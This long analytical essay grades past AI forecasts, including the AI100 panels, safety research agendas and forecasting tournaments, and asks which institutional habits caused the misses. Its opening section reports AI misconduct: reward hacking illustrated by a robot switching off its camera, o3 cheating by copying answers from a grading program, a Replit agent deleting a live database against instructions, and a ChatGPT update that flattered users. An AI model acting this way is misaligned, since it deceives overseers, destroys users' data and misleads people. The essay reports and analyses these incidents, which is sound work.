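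Reward hacking is the least intuitive of these. Suppose the robot loses one point for each mess it can see and 0.2 points of effort for each mess it cleans. With ten messes in the room, it scores −2 if it cleans them all and 0 if it switches off its camera. Training for a higher score will favour switching off the camera if the robot ever happens to try it.

The paper gave no dates but implied that such failures would occur in real systems, and four of the five have. In 2025 METR, a group that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one attempt, the model found the correct answer inside the grading program and returned it without doing the work. That July, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it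 flattered users, which the company traced partly to training on their thumbs-up ratings. This was a failure of oversight, since people approved of answers that weren't good for them. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Unsafe exploration has caused less trouble, mainly because developers can let a language model make its mistakes on an isolated computer.

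*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems to real cases to find what the original definitions leave out. In the Uber crash, for example, a better learning algorithm would have fixed only part of what went wrong. The software was at fault, but Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and the person at the wheel was watching a television show.

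In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel had met eight years earlier, and published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those who voted there. Most are recommendations, which the grading scheme leaves out. But one states that there is no consensus and that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", which directly contradicts the doubt about superhuman robots that AI100 had published four months earlier. Another states that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who later ran competing companies, all signed the principles.

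*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came closest to the dangers that experts list in 2026. Its 26 authors looked about five years ahead and expected AI to make attacks cheaper, better targeted and harder to trace. They divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones.

The political threats arrived roughly on schedule. In March 2022 someone broadcast a crude fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The digital threats took longer. The report had discussed software that writes a convincing scam email for each victim. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent such emails to volunteers, and 54% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary spam. The physical threats have mostly come from armies so far. Terrorists have not used swarms of self-guided drones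 in any major attack, though the report had called such attacks only plausible.

Brundage and colleagues covered both hacking and fakes thirteen months before the National Academies' cybersecurity workshop, though few governments were reading about the subject from anyone but the academies. Like the panels, the two safety papers had people in common, since Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both.

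### Did the people who worried foresee language models?

People outside the panels mostly did not judge better. The standard examples in safety research were robots, game-playing programs and imaginary superintelligences. In 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI, and MIRI collected the replies that dealt with safety. Nick Bostrom's institute proposed work on oversight, reward hacking, machines that accept interruption, and learning what people value. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted a theory of superintelligent machines before anyone built one, because he thought trial and error would be too dangerous. In MIRI's excerpts, neither reply singles out software that learns from text.

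Paul Christiano, another author of *Concrete Problems*, came closer in a November 2016 blog post. He argued that people might build general AI by scaling up methods much like the existing ones, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and he advised safety researchers to plan for that case. This was a far better guess than that of JASON, which two months later gave deep learning only a small part in any future general AI. But Christiano presented it as a possibility, and he didn't say that training on text would lead to general AI.

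His next project shows how safety research fed into language models. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A second network learned to give each clip a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

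If A's score is one point higher, for instance, A should win 73% of the time. The robot then trained to raise its score, and about 900 comparisons were enough. The method was meant for oversight, but OpenAI later used it, with answers in place of video clips, to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, the product that started the current AI race.

These researchers were right about several risks because their arguments didn't depend on the type of machine. Any system trained to maximize a score may find a way to raise it that its designers didn't want. This applies to a cleaning robot and to a chatbot that flatters its users. The arguments were no use for predicting timing, though, and safety-minded people who paid attention to language models early could overreact. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, having seen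 "no strong evidence" of misuse so far.

### The White House report

The fairest comparison with AI100's report is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the US government's National Science and Technology Council published six weeks later. It drew on five public workshops and 161 written comments, and it cited AI100.

Many of the people the council consulted wanted it to leave long-term risks alone. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, recalled that researchers at the workshops had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. In its own comment, which MIRI reprinted in part, AAAI said most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. AAAI also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and asked whether some machine decisions should be slowed down so people could supervise them. Baum (2016) argued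 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people should stop debating which kind of risk was worse and deal with both.

The council thought human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, but it asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting closer. It published three kinds of answer. The first was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as all the housework a person can do. The second was a single method that worked where people had previously needed several. The third was transfer learning, and the council gave the hypothetical example of a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

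By 2020, GPT-3 clearly showed the second sign and much of the third, though robots were still bad at housework. Anyone in government who had kept the list would have had a reason to pay attention more than two years before ChatGPT. The council recommended regular reports on such milestones, but the administration that made the recommendation left office three months later. The council also warned that monitoring would get harder if competition made companies secretive. It has become harder now that the leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

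The council avoided two of AI100's mistakes. It expected self-driving cars to save many lives "in the long run", without calling them imminent, and it expected AI to help attackers as well as defenders in computer security. Its report also had a section on weapons. Some of this is due to a wider remit and vaguer wording. The council also shared AI100's central premise, noting that each application seemed to need its own methods.

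Other government advisers were more excitable. In January 2017 CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, listed ten striking results from 2016 and concluded that AI was "fundamentally unpredictable". It reported that machines had matched people at recognising conversational speech. Miles Brundage had given speech recognition a 60% chance of being "essentially solved" by his deadline, but he marked that forecast false because the systems still fell short of people in a broad sense. CNA was broadly right to expect surprises, but it took some company claims too literally.

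### Radiologists and robotaxis

One of the boldest forecasts of the period came from Geoffrey Hinton, who had far more technical success than most panel members. His Toronto group had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. He told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because he thought deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals ignored him, and in 2025 they offered a record number of training places, about 1,200. If they had followed his advice, the country would now have roughly 10,000 fewer radiologists. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. AI100's panel, which merely doubted that radiology would be fully automated by 2031, judged this much better.

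In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, using a small number of cars with an employee in the front seat. Musk had a product to sell, so his dates are weak evidence of what informed people believed, but they show that the panel's prediction of "soon" was mild for its time.

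It would be unfair to judge individuals only by their famous failures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028. Most experts thought that date absurdly early. It no longer looks absurd, though it may still prove too early.

The table grades the main claims, apart from the researchers' numerical forecasts.

| Claim | Who | Horizon | Grade | Reason |
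|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning systems will game their rewards | Amodei and colleagues | None given | Right | Common in current models |
| AI will make attacks cheaper and better targeted | Brundage and colleagues | About 2023 | Partly right | Fakes came on time, automated hacking later |
| Machines will surpass people at more and more tasks | National Science and Technology Council | 2036 | Right | Already true, but few people doubted it |
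| Human-level general AI is very unlikely | National Science and Technology Council | 2036 | Still open | Less secure than in 2016 |
| Deep learning will make it pointless to train radiologists | Hinton | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong | Demand for them has grown |
| A Tesla will cross the United States by itself | Musk | End of 2017 | Wrong | The trip did not take place |
| A million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | Musk | 2020 | Wrong | The first small service began in 2025 |

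### Forecasters who had already seen GPT-3

People kept underestimating language models even after the first impressive ones appeared. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI would score on several benchmarks, or standard tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them, and the forecasters expected about 13% a year later, but the actual figure was 50%.

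*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers had improved by the contest's second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead describes the experts as further off than the forecasters. Both papers describe the errors as underestimates.

A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants and points towards the superforecasters as the more cautious group. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

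| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These people weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

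Part of the explanation may be that test scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. On a standard (logistic) S-curve, a score that rises from 1% to 7% in one period will reach 36% after a second period of the same length and 81% after a third. Someone who has seen only the first period will probably expect a gain of about six points in the second.

The error persisted into last winter. In a survey from November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was about five years too late, although GPT-5.2 solved only five of 15 problems, so luck could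 have changed its score a lot.

This evidence makes the panels' failure to foresee language models look much more ordinary, but it covers only part of their record. Coefficient Giving (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The 2016 researchers were also about right on the total. The widespread underestimate mainly concerns text, code and mathematics since about 2020, so it doesn't excuse what AI100's panel wrote about cars, where RAND's researchers and Rodney Brooks had been more careful.

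A good record on such questions also doesn't settle whom to believe about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far and their views on long-term risks. Musk's wrong predictions of when robotaxis would arrive are therefore a poor reason to dismiss his warnings about AI, and the safety researchers' success in predicting reward hacking is only limited support for their larger fears.

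## Did the same institutions do better when they tried again?

AI100 planned from the start to revisit its subject every five years, so its reports are the best evidence of whether an institution improved with practice. A second panel reported in September 2021 and a third in November 2026. AAAI and the Royal Society also studied AI again but asked different questions.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, led the second AI100 panel, which had 17 members, like the first. The Standing Committee gave the panel 12 questions that AI100 now puts to every new panel. One is about the prospects for more general AI and another is about the most pressing dangers, so a panel can no longer pass over either subject.

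Of the second panel's 17 members, 13 worked in the United States or Canada, compared with 15 in 2016, although the World Economic Forum described the members as coming from across the world. The mix of disciplines changed more. The second panel included a philosopher, a cognitive scientist and several scholars of law and society. Only one member, the MIT roboticist Julie Shah, had served on the first.

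### What the second panel marked in the first report

The 2021 panel added hover-over notes to the online version of the 2016 report. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) summarised the main differences. The first panel had concentrated on North America and left out defence. The second wrote about governments treating an "AI race" as a matter of national security, and about scientists whose views on military uses affected what they chose to research.

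The notes also criticised the first panel for often following a possible harm with an abstract description of a better future that "careful deployment" could bring. Littman and colleagues wrote that by 2021 many of these harms were no longer hypothetical, and that better technology alone would not remove them.

This criticism was honest and mostly fair, but it was about framing. None of the comparisons in the summary covers whether a forecast came true, although 2020, the date the first panel had cited for self-driving cars, had already passed. The notes therefore gave little help to readers who hoped to learn from the first panel's failed predictions.

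### What the second panel expected of language models

AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) came out 14 months before ChatGPT. Its panel called recent progress in language processing a major leap. The panel said models such as GPT-3 could produce news stories, poems and computer code that often looked like human work, and listed chatbots and writing aids among their uses. This was much closer to what followed than anything the first panel had written about language.

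The panel then argued that these models did not deeply understand the texts they processed, and that this fundamentally limited their usefulness in many sensitive applications. The panel was partly right, in that chatbots still make mistakes that sound confident, which is a good reason to keep them away from some decisions. But many doctors and lawyers now use them.

The panel thought the field was still far from general AI, which was a fair description of 2021. It looked for progress in three abilities: learning without labelled examples, learning continually across many subjects, and carrying skills from one task to another. Language models soon became very good at learning without labels and at carrying skills between tasks. They are still weak at continual learning because a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The panel added that AI might never gain common sense or general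 intelligence without closer contact with the physical world. That claim is unsettled, but it looks weaker now that models trained mostly on text and images can do so much.

The worst forecast came in the answer to the twelfth question, which asked whether building human ways of thinking into machines works in the long run. The panel thought that limits on computing power, data and model size were already pushing researchers back towards specially designed components. It concluded that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end."

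That sentence can't be tested under the grading scheme because it contains the word "may". As framing, it was badly wrong, because deep networks are even more dominant today. The panel also expected that further progress would probably need hand-coded methods as well as faster processors and more data. This was partly right, like the first panel's forecast that traditional AI would return, but processors and data contributed far more than hand-coded methods.

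### How the limits of 2021 gave way

Two results from early 2022 show why those limits mattered less than the panel thought. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of word pieces in the training text. DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion weights on 300 billion word pieces, which comes to about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion word pieces, or about 5.9 × 10²³. The second model did better on almost every test at a quarter of the size. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, so part of the apparent limit on model size was just a poor use of computing power.

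The other result came from OpenAI, which used people's preferences between answers to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The second panel couldn't have known about either result, but it did have other evidence. OpenAI had published its scaling law for language models twenty months before the panel reported. In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, where AI100 is based, published a long report on what they called foundation models. These are single models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. So researchers had already named the alternative to "careful, unique construction" when the panel reported.

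But the error was common. The professional forecasters whom Jacob Steinhardt paid in the same year also expected far too little of language models. And a scaling law predicts only how well a model guesses the next word, not whether a slightly better guesser will be able to write a working program. The second panel deserves more blame than the first for underrating general-purpose models, but not much more than other specialists of its time.

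The later report covered risks better than the earlier one. Its chapter on dangers had sections on treating AI as a cure-all, statistical approaches to justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine, but none on losing control of an AI system. The chapter's examples now included fabricated video.

### The third panel looks back

AI100's 2026 panel addressed the underestimate in its last takeaway, which Smith reproduces. The panel said that few people predicted where AI would be today "even five years ago", and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues.

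One of its members, Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, was more specific in an interview with hpd, *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*. He said the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment". He explained that researchers had assumed more intelligent machines would need new scientific ideas, and were surprised by how much progress they could make by scaling up what they already had.

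That explains why the models improved so quickly, but not why so many people started using them at once. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 for more than two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. ChatGPT differed partly in its training and partly in that anyone could open a free web page and type a question. The public response surprised OpenAI's own staff, and a panel that understood scaling perfectly could still have failed to predict it.

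The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, took up the same subject in a talk at Stanford on 18 November. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), he ended by returning to the 2021 predictions and asking why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The question is awkward for the programme because in 2021 AI100 had advertised its authors' "insider's" perspective as one of two features that made its reports unique.

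The third panel was smaller, with 12 members. Three of them work in Germany, according to idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026). Rahwan told hpd that some authors had met during a conference in Singapore, but that they made the most progress at a writing workshop in Oxford in early 2026. The Standing Committee and other colleagues then gave many rounds of comments. This process was closer to AI100's in 2016 than to the National Academies' anonymous review.

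It is also slow for a subject that moves this fast. In May, between the workshop and publication, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. The panel warned in the report, as Constantin quotes it, that the text "will be out of date by the time you read it".

### Is scaling running out?

The third panel's most important forecast is that scaling in its old form is reaching its limits. It thinks new, high-quality data is running short and computing power for the best models costs too much. Constantin reports that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

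The second panel had named the same two shortages in 2021, just before several years of rapid gains. That is a reason to be wary of the new forecast, though the shortages could still limit progress later than the panel first expected.

For text, a rough calculation supports the third panel. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people had published about 300 trillion word pieces of usable text. Chinchilla's proportions, about 20 word pieces for each weight, would match that much text with a model of 15 trillion weights. Training it would take

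6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations

or some 1,300 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing at least fourfold a year, and five years of fourfold growth is a factor of 1,024. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the text would run short in about 2027 or 2028. Developers can put this off by reusing text, adding video, or having models generate problems whose answers a computer can check.

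The panel's proposed way forward was more reasoning, but that also uses a lot of computing power. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and often tries several approaches. This adds to the cost of every answer, whereas training is mostly a one-off expense. Suppose a company could get the same improvement either from a larger model that costs $1 billion more to train, or from longer reasoning that costs an extra cent per answer. Reasoning would be cheaper for the first 100 billion answers. A service with 500 million users who each ask 20 questions a week would reach that number in ten weeks, though the period would be longer in practice because a larger model also costs more to run. Longer reasoning therefore makes sense for a hard research problem, but a popular chatbot that uses it is still limited by the shortage of computing power.

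Whether the panel is right will depend heavily on what counts as scaling. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning, more computing power when models answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and found in October 2026 that so far they had. The panel may well be right if scaling means only larger models and more text, but if reasoning also counts, scaling has not run out and the panel has only described its next form.

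Todd was grading his own forecasts, and he covered only 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had been the most cautious, and that AI experts had also underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who always expects fast progress will look accurate in a period of fast progress, so his findings are limited evidence about the next five years.

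### AAAI asks the field

AAAI had asked researchers the scaling question the year before. Its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chaired a new presidential panel, which reported in March 2025 on 17 topics in AI research. The 25 members included Wooldridge and both chairs of the 2009 Asilomar study, Horvitz and Selman. Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni and Peter Stone, who had all been on AI100's first panel, served with Stuart Russell, that panel's fiercest critic.

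The panel also surveyed the wider field and received 475 responses, 67% from people in universities and 19% from people in company research. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI. Most respondents also disagreed that research on general AI should stop until someone could guarantee its safety.

This was a clear improvement on 2009, when AAAI had reported the general mood of 25 people. A reader can now see that a quarter of the respondents did not share the majority's doubts. But 76% is a share of people and says little about how probable they thought success was. If the doubters meant a 10% chance and everyone else meant 60%, the average is

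0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 60% = 22%

whereas with 2% and 40% it is about 11%. A government deciding how much to spend on precautions would want to know which.

The sample may be biased towards doubt. University researchers can rarely afford to scale anything, so they have an interest in new ideas being needed, while researchers at the largest AI companies have the opposite interest. The survey also gave no timeframe and did not define "current approaches". OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only six months before the report, and today's agents combine that method with larger networks, more reinforcement learning and conventional software. Respondents would disagree about whether this is scaling or the new idea some had been waiting for. The claim is therefore still open, and people could keep disputing it even after general AI arrived.

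### Claims to check in 2031

AI100's fourth panel is due in 2031. The third panel's takeaways contain no probabilities and hardly any dates, so the table includes a suggested test for each expectation.

| Expectation in the 2026 report | A possible test in 2031 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling will meet limits of data and computing power | The largest training run uses less than 32 times the computing power of the largest in 2026, which means less than a doubling each year | Text is running short, but Todd finds that more training still helps |
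| Progress will depend more on reasoning | Longer reasoning improves results more than a larger model does for the same money | Favourable, since the leading models already reason before they answer |
| Smaller models will matter more | The most widely used models have fewer weights than those of 2026 | Hard to check, because leading companies keep the sizes secret |
| Other fields that think themselves immune may soon change fundamentally | Most fields on a list drawn up now have changed by an agreed measure | Too early, and the takeaway does not name the fields |
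| Investment in AI may be a bubble | Spending on AI data centres falls by half within two years | The panel could not see AI's effect in company returns or national statistics |
| The next five years will surprise people as much as the last five, if the pace holds | Experts' forecasts from 2026 score worse than 0.25 on the Brier scale | None yet, since it needs forecasts recorded in advance |

The wording about other fields comes from the fuller list of takeaways that idw published, which gives journalism, music and retail as earlier examples of industries that technology overturned.

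Predicting surprise is modest and sensible, but it gives readers little to act on. City officials deciding whether to train more teachers or build another power station need to know which direction the surprise is likely to take. The panel could have given a range for, say, the share of freelance projects that AI agents will be able to complete by 2031.

### The Royal Society's narrower questions

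The Royal Society returned to AI several times after 2017, each time with a narrower subject. *The online information environment* (2022) covered false scientific information and also fabricated video, which the Society's machine-learning group had not discussed. In an experiment for that project, researchers showed people five videos and warned them that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random.

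In October 2023 the Society and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science to try to make a language model produce scientific disinformation. *Science in the age of AI*, the Society's 2024 report, warned that opaque models make research harder to reproduce and that university scientists depend on computing power and data that companies control.

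These projects filled gaps, and the two practical tests produced the kind of evidence that the Society's 2017 report had mostly taken from others. The projects also avoided most of the difficulty of forecasting by studying existing technology. None set out to check the machine-learning group's expectations for 2022 to 2027, so the Society's later work shows better coverage of risks but gives little evidence of how good its foresight was.

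### Did accuracy follow?

The table compares the rounds but leaves out the National Academies' second study of work, which gave more attention than the first to AI's effects on office jobs.

| Round | Scope | Members | Probabilities | Review of earlier claims | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | City life in North America to 2030, without military uses | 17, mostly AI researchers | None | None, as the first report | Wrong about cars and about separate systems for each task |
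| AI100, 2021 | 12 standing questions, with some attention to security | 17, with more from law, philosophy and social science | None | Notes on the first report's scope and tone | Better on harms, wrong about deep learning |
| AI100, 2026 | The same questions, with military uses prominent | 12, including three in Germany | None in the takeaways | Admits that few foresaw the pace; its chair revisited the 2021 predictions | Too early to judge |
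| AAAI, 2009 | Long-term futures | 25, nearly all AI researchers | None | None | Too comfortable about long-term risks, by its chairs' later accounts of opinion |
| AAAI, 2025 | 17 research topics | 25 AI researchers, plus a survey | Shares of opinion only | Not part of its task | Still open on general AI |
| Royal Society, 2017 | Machine learning, mainly in the UK | 14, mostly in computing and statistics | None | None | Right about narrow medical uses, silent on fakes |
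| Royal Society, 2022–2024 | Online information, then science | Separate groups for each subject | None for AI's future | Not part of its task | Good on existing harms, few forecasts |

The biggest change between the rounds was in scope, and coverage of risks improved with it. Once the Standing Committee stopped excluding military uses, AI100's panels wrote about them. The second panel's more varied membership may also have helped it take social harms seriously, but the passage of time explains this at least as well. By 2021 the biased hospital program, the Dutch benefits scandal and deepfakes were all publicly known, so a panel needed less foresight to put such harms first.

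Forecasts of what AI would be able to do did not clearly improve. AI100's first two panels both underrated general-purpose models, the second even though GPT-3 already existed. That is only one completed repeat, so it doesn't show that practice never helps. None of the panels stated probabilities, so we also can't tell whether doing so would have improved their forecasts. Adding lawyers and philosophers was unlikely to correct the sentence about deep learning, which was a technical judgement that many computer scientists shared.

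## Which institutional habits caused the misses?

AI100 changed its charge, its chapters and some of its membership between 2016 and 2021, but its second panel still underrated general-purpose models. This is evidence that those three habits were not the main cause of that error. The habits may still explain other errors. Besides misjudging what AI would be able to do, mainly with cars and language models, the panels made a separate kind of error by leaving out or playing down several dangers that later mattered.

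It is reasonable to suspect that a habit caused an error if it could plausibly have produced the error, it left traces in the text, and groups without the habit avoided the error. Most of the suspected habits don't meet the last condition, because groups without them made the same errors.

### Charges that settled the subject in advance

A panel's charge determines, before the members first meet, what they will leave out. AI100 is an unusually clear case because Horvitz's founding memo of 2014 records what he wanted the programme to study, and the Standing Committee later narrowed the scope of the first report.

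| Topic in the memo | Horvitz's question | Treatment in 2016 | Does the charge explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfare | What new autonomy in weapons might competition produce? | Left out | Yes |
| Criminal uses | What could malicious software do if it learned about people across all their devices? | A few remarks | Partly, though cities have crime |
| Democracy | Could machines change people's votes by stealth? | A few remarks | Partly, since politics was not one of the eight domains |
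| Loss of control | Is it possible, and what would make it less likely? | Dismissed | No, since a limit of 2030 justifies only silence |
| Technical surprises | How well have people predicted AI in the past? | A short history of the field, with no check of old forecasts | No |

The Standing Committee, which included Horvitz, set the limits to keep the task manageable, not because it had overlooked warfare. The White House and JASON, whose remits included defence, both wrote about military AI within five months. AI100's later panels also wrote about it after the restriction ended.

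The panel's time horizon did not cause the miss, since ChatGPT came out six years into the fifteen-year period the panel had to consider. According to Grosz and Stone, the panel's charge was to identify "possible advances" and their potential influences, so the panel could have discussed a general-purpose language model without calling it likely.

The Royal Society's terms of reference had a different weakness. They left out automated decisions inside government because other bodies were studying them. That is sensible if those bodies do the work and reach the same readers, but otherwise a topic can be missed. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set A-level grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of teachers' proposed grades, and the government abandoned the results within days.

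The panels' assigned scope explains almost all of their silence about weapons and some of their thin treatment of crime and politics. It doesn't explain why they misjudged AI's capabilities. JASON was free to write about general AI at length and still expected little from deep learning. The White House also had a wide remit, yet it thought each application needed its own methods.

### Writing against the headlines

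AI100's overview opens by saying that the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels "are fictional". Its summary presents the finding about threats to humankind as contrary to "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. People who write to correct someone else tend to address that person's questions. The panel concluded that the robots from the films were not coming, but never considered whether a very capable system might be hard to control.

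Before the panel was formed, Horvitz wrote in his memo that anxieties about losing control "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He thought studies could reduce these anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or by guiding efforts to make them less likely. The panel did no such study, but it told readers that superhuman robots were probably infeasible.

Grosz and Stone recall that the panel gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober report. In practice, the panel dismissed the press's fears but shared its hopes for self-driving cars.

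Irritation with outsiders may have contributed to the misses. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces how prestigious scientists and entrepreneurs warned between 2014 and 2018 that AI threatened humanity's existence, and how their statements influenced policy documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Galanos calls them "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who speak about another. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommended including them in policymaking.

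That fits much of the press coverage, but Stuart Russell, who led the criticism of AI100's report, was as expert in AI as anyone on its panel. More AI expertise would not have been a reliable remedy either, since AI100's panel was mostly AI experts and it published the least supported claim in any of these reports.

The White House science office faced the same headlines that autumn and had read AI100's report, yet it wrote calmly about general AI without declaring anything impossible. So the pressure to reassure people was real, but it could be resisted. That pressure also reached beyond the learned societies. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* quotes the House of Lords committee on AI, which decided in 2018 that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The committee's members were politicians, although they had taken evidence from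 learned societies.

The same panel also told the public that most people's labour might eventually be worth too little to live on, so it seems to have wanted to dispel one particular fear rather than reassure people generally.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, sets out the safety rule that this approach neglects: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose that looking into a danger costs *c*, that the disaster would cost *L*, and that looking has a chance *p* of preventing it. Looking is worthwhile if

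*p* > *c* ÷ *L*

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion is enough to justify a $10 million research programme. Since anyone can imagine a disaster big enough to justify any expense, this rule applies only when there is some reason to think the chance of disaster is not vanishingly small. There was such a reason in 2016, when most of the AAAI fellows who answered Oren Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence eventually. The habit of overlooking this rule continued after the panels. Price complains that well-qualified commentators on AI were still doing it in 2023.

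The panel's habit of writing to counter alarming headlines is the best available explanation for the sentence about superhuman robots. It probably also led the panel to say little about misuse. It did not affect the forecast about cars, because there was no public alarm about traffic jams to counter.

### The pull of agreement

Research on climate science suggests another way that expert reports come to omit grave possibilities. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed several comparisons of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projections with later measurements. The projections were mostly about right or too low. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

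Brysse and colleagues call scientists' tendency towards cautious predictions "erring on the side of least drama". They trace it partly to scientific values, such as restraint and scepticism, and partly to fear of attack. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

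A need for agreement can make this worse. Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson explain how in *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* (Scientific American, 2019), which summarises *Discerning Experts*, their book with colleagues on how scientists make assessments. Suppose most experts put some quantity between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, so that range becomes the consensus and the higher estimate is left out.

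The IPCC's 2007 report similarly left future changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets out of its sea level projections, because the panel could not agree how fast the ice might start to slide into the sea. It projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Oreskes and Oppenheimer worked on both the article and the book, so the two are not independent. Brysse and colleagues also report that the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, projected too much warming. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard rejected the wider claim that climate scientists had completely underestimated the problem, and said their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

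The same mechanism could affect a panel about AI. If each of 17 members would independently accept a given sentence with probability *a*, the chance that all of them accept it is *a*¹⁷, which is 42% when *a* is 0.95 and only 2% when *a* is 0.8. Real members persuade each other and rarely vote on every sentence, but a warning that four-fifths of a panel supports could still be left out.

However, if 17 cautious panelists had deleted whatever they couldn't all accept, they should also have deleted their boldest sentences, such as "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace." Even Rodney Brooks, who later published much more cautious dates, put his name to that one. A panel that could not agree about superhuman robots would most likely have left them out or written that its members disagreed.

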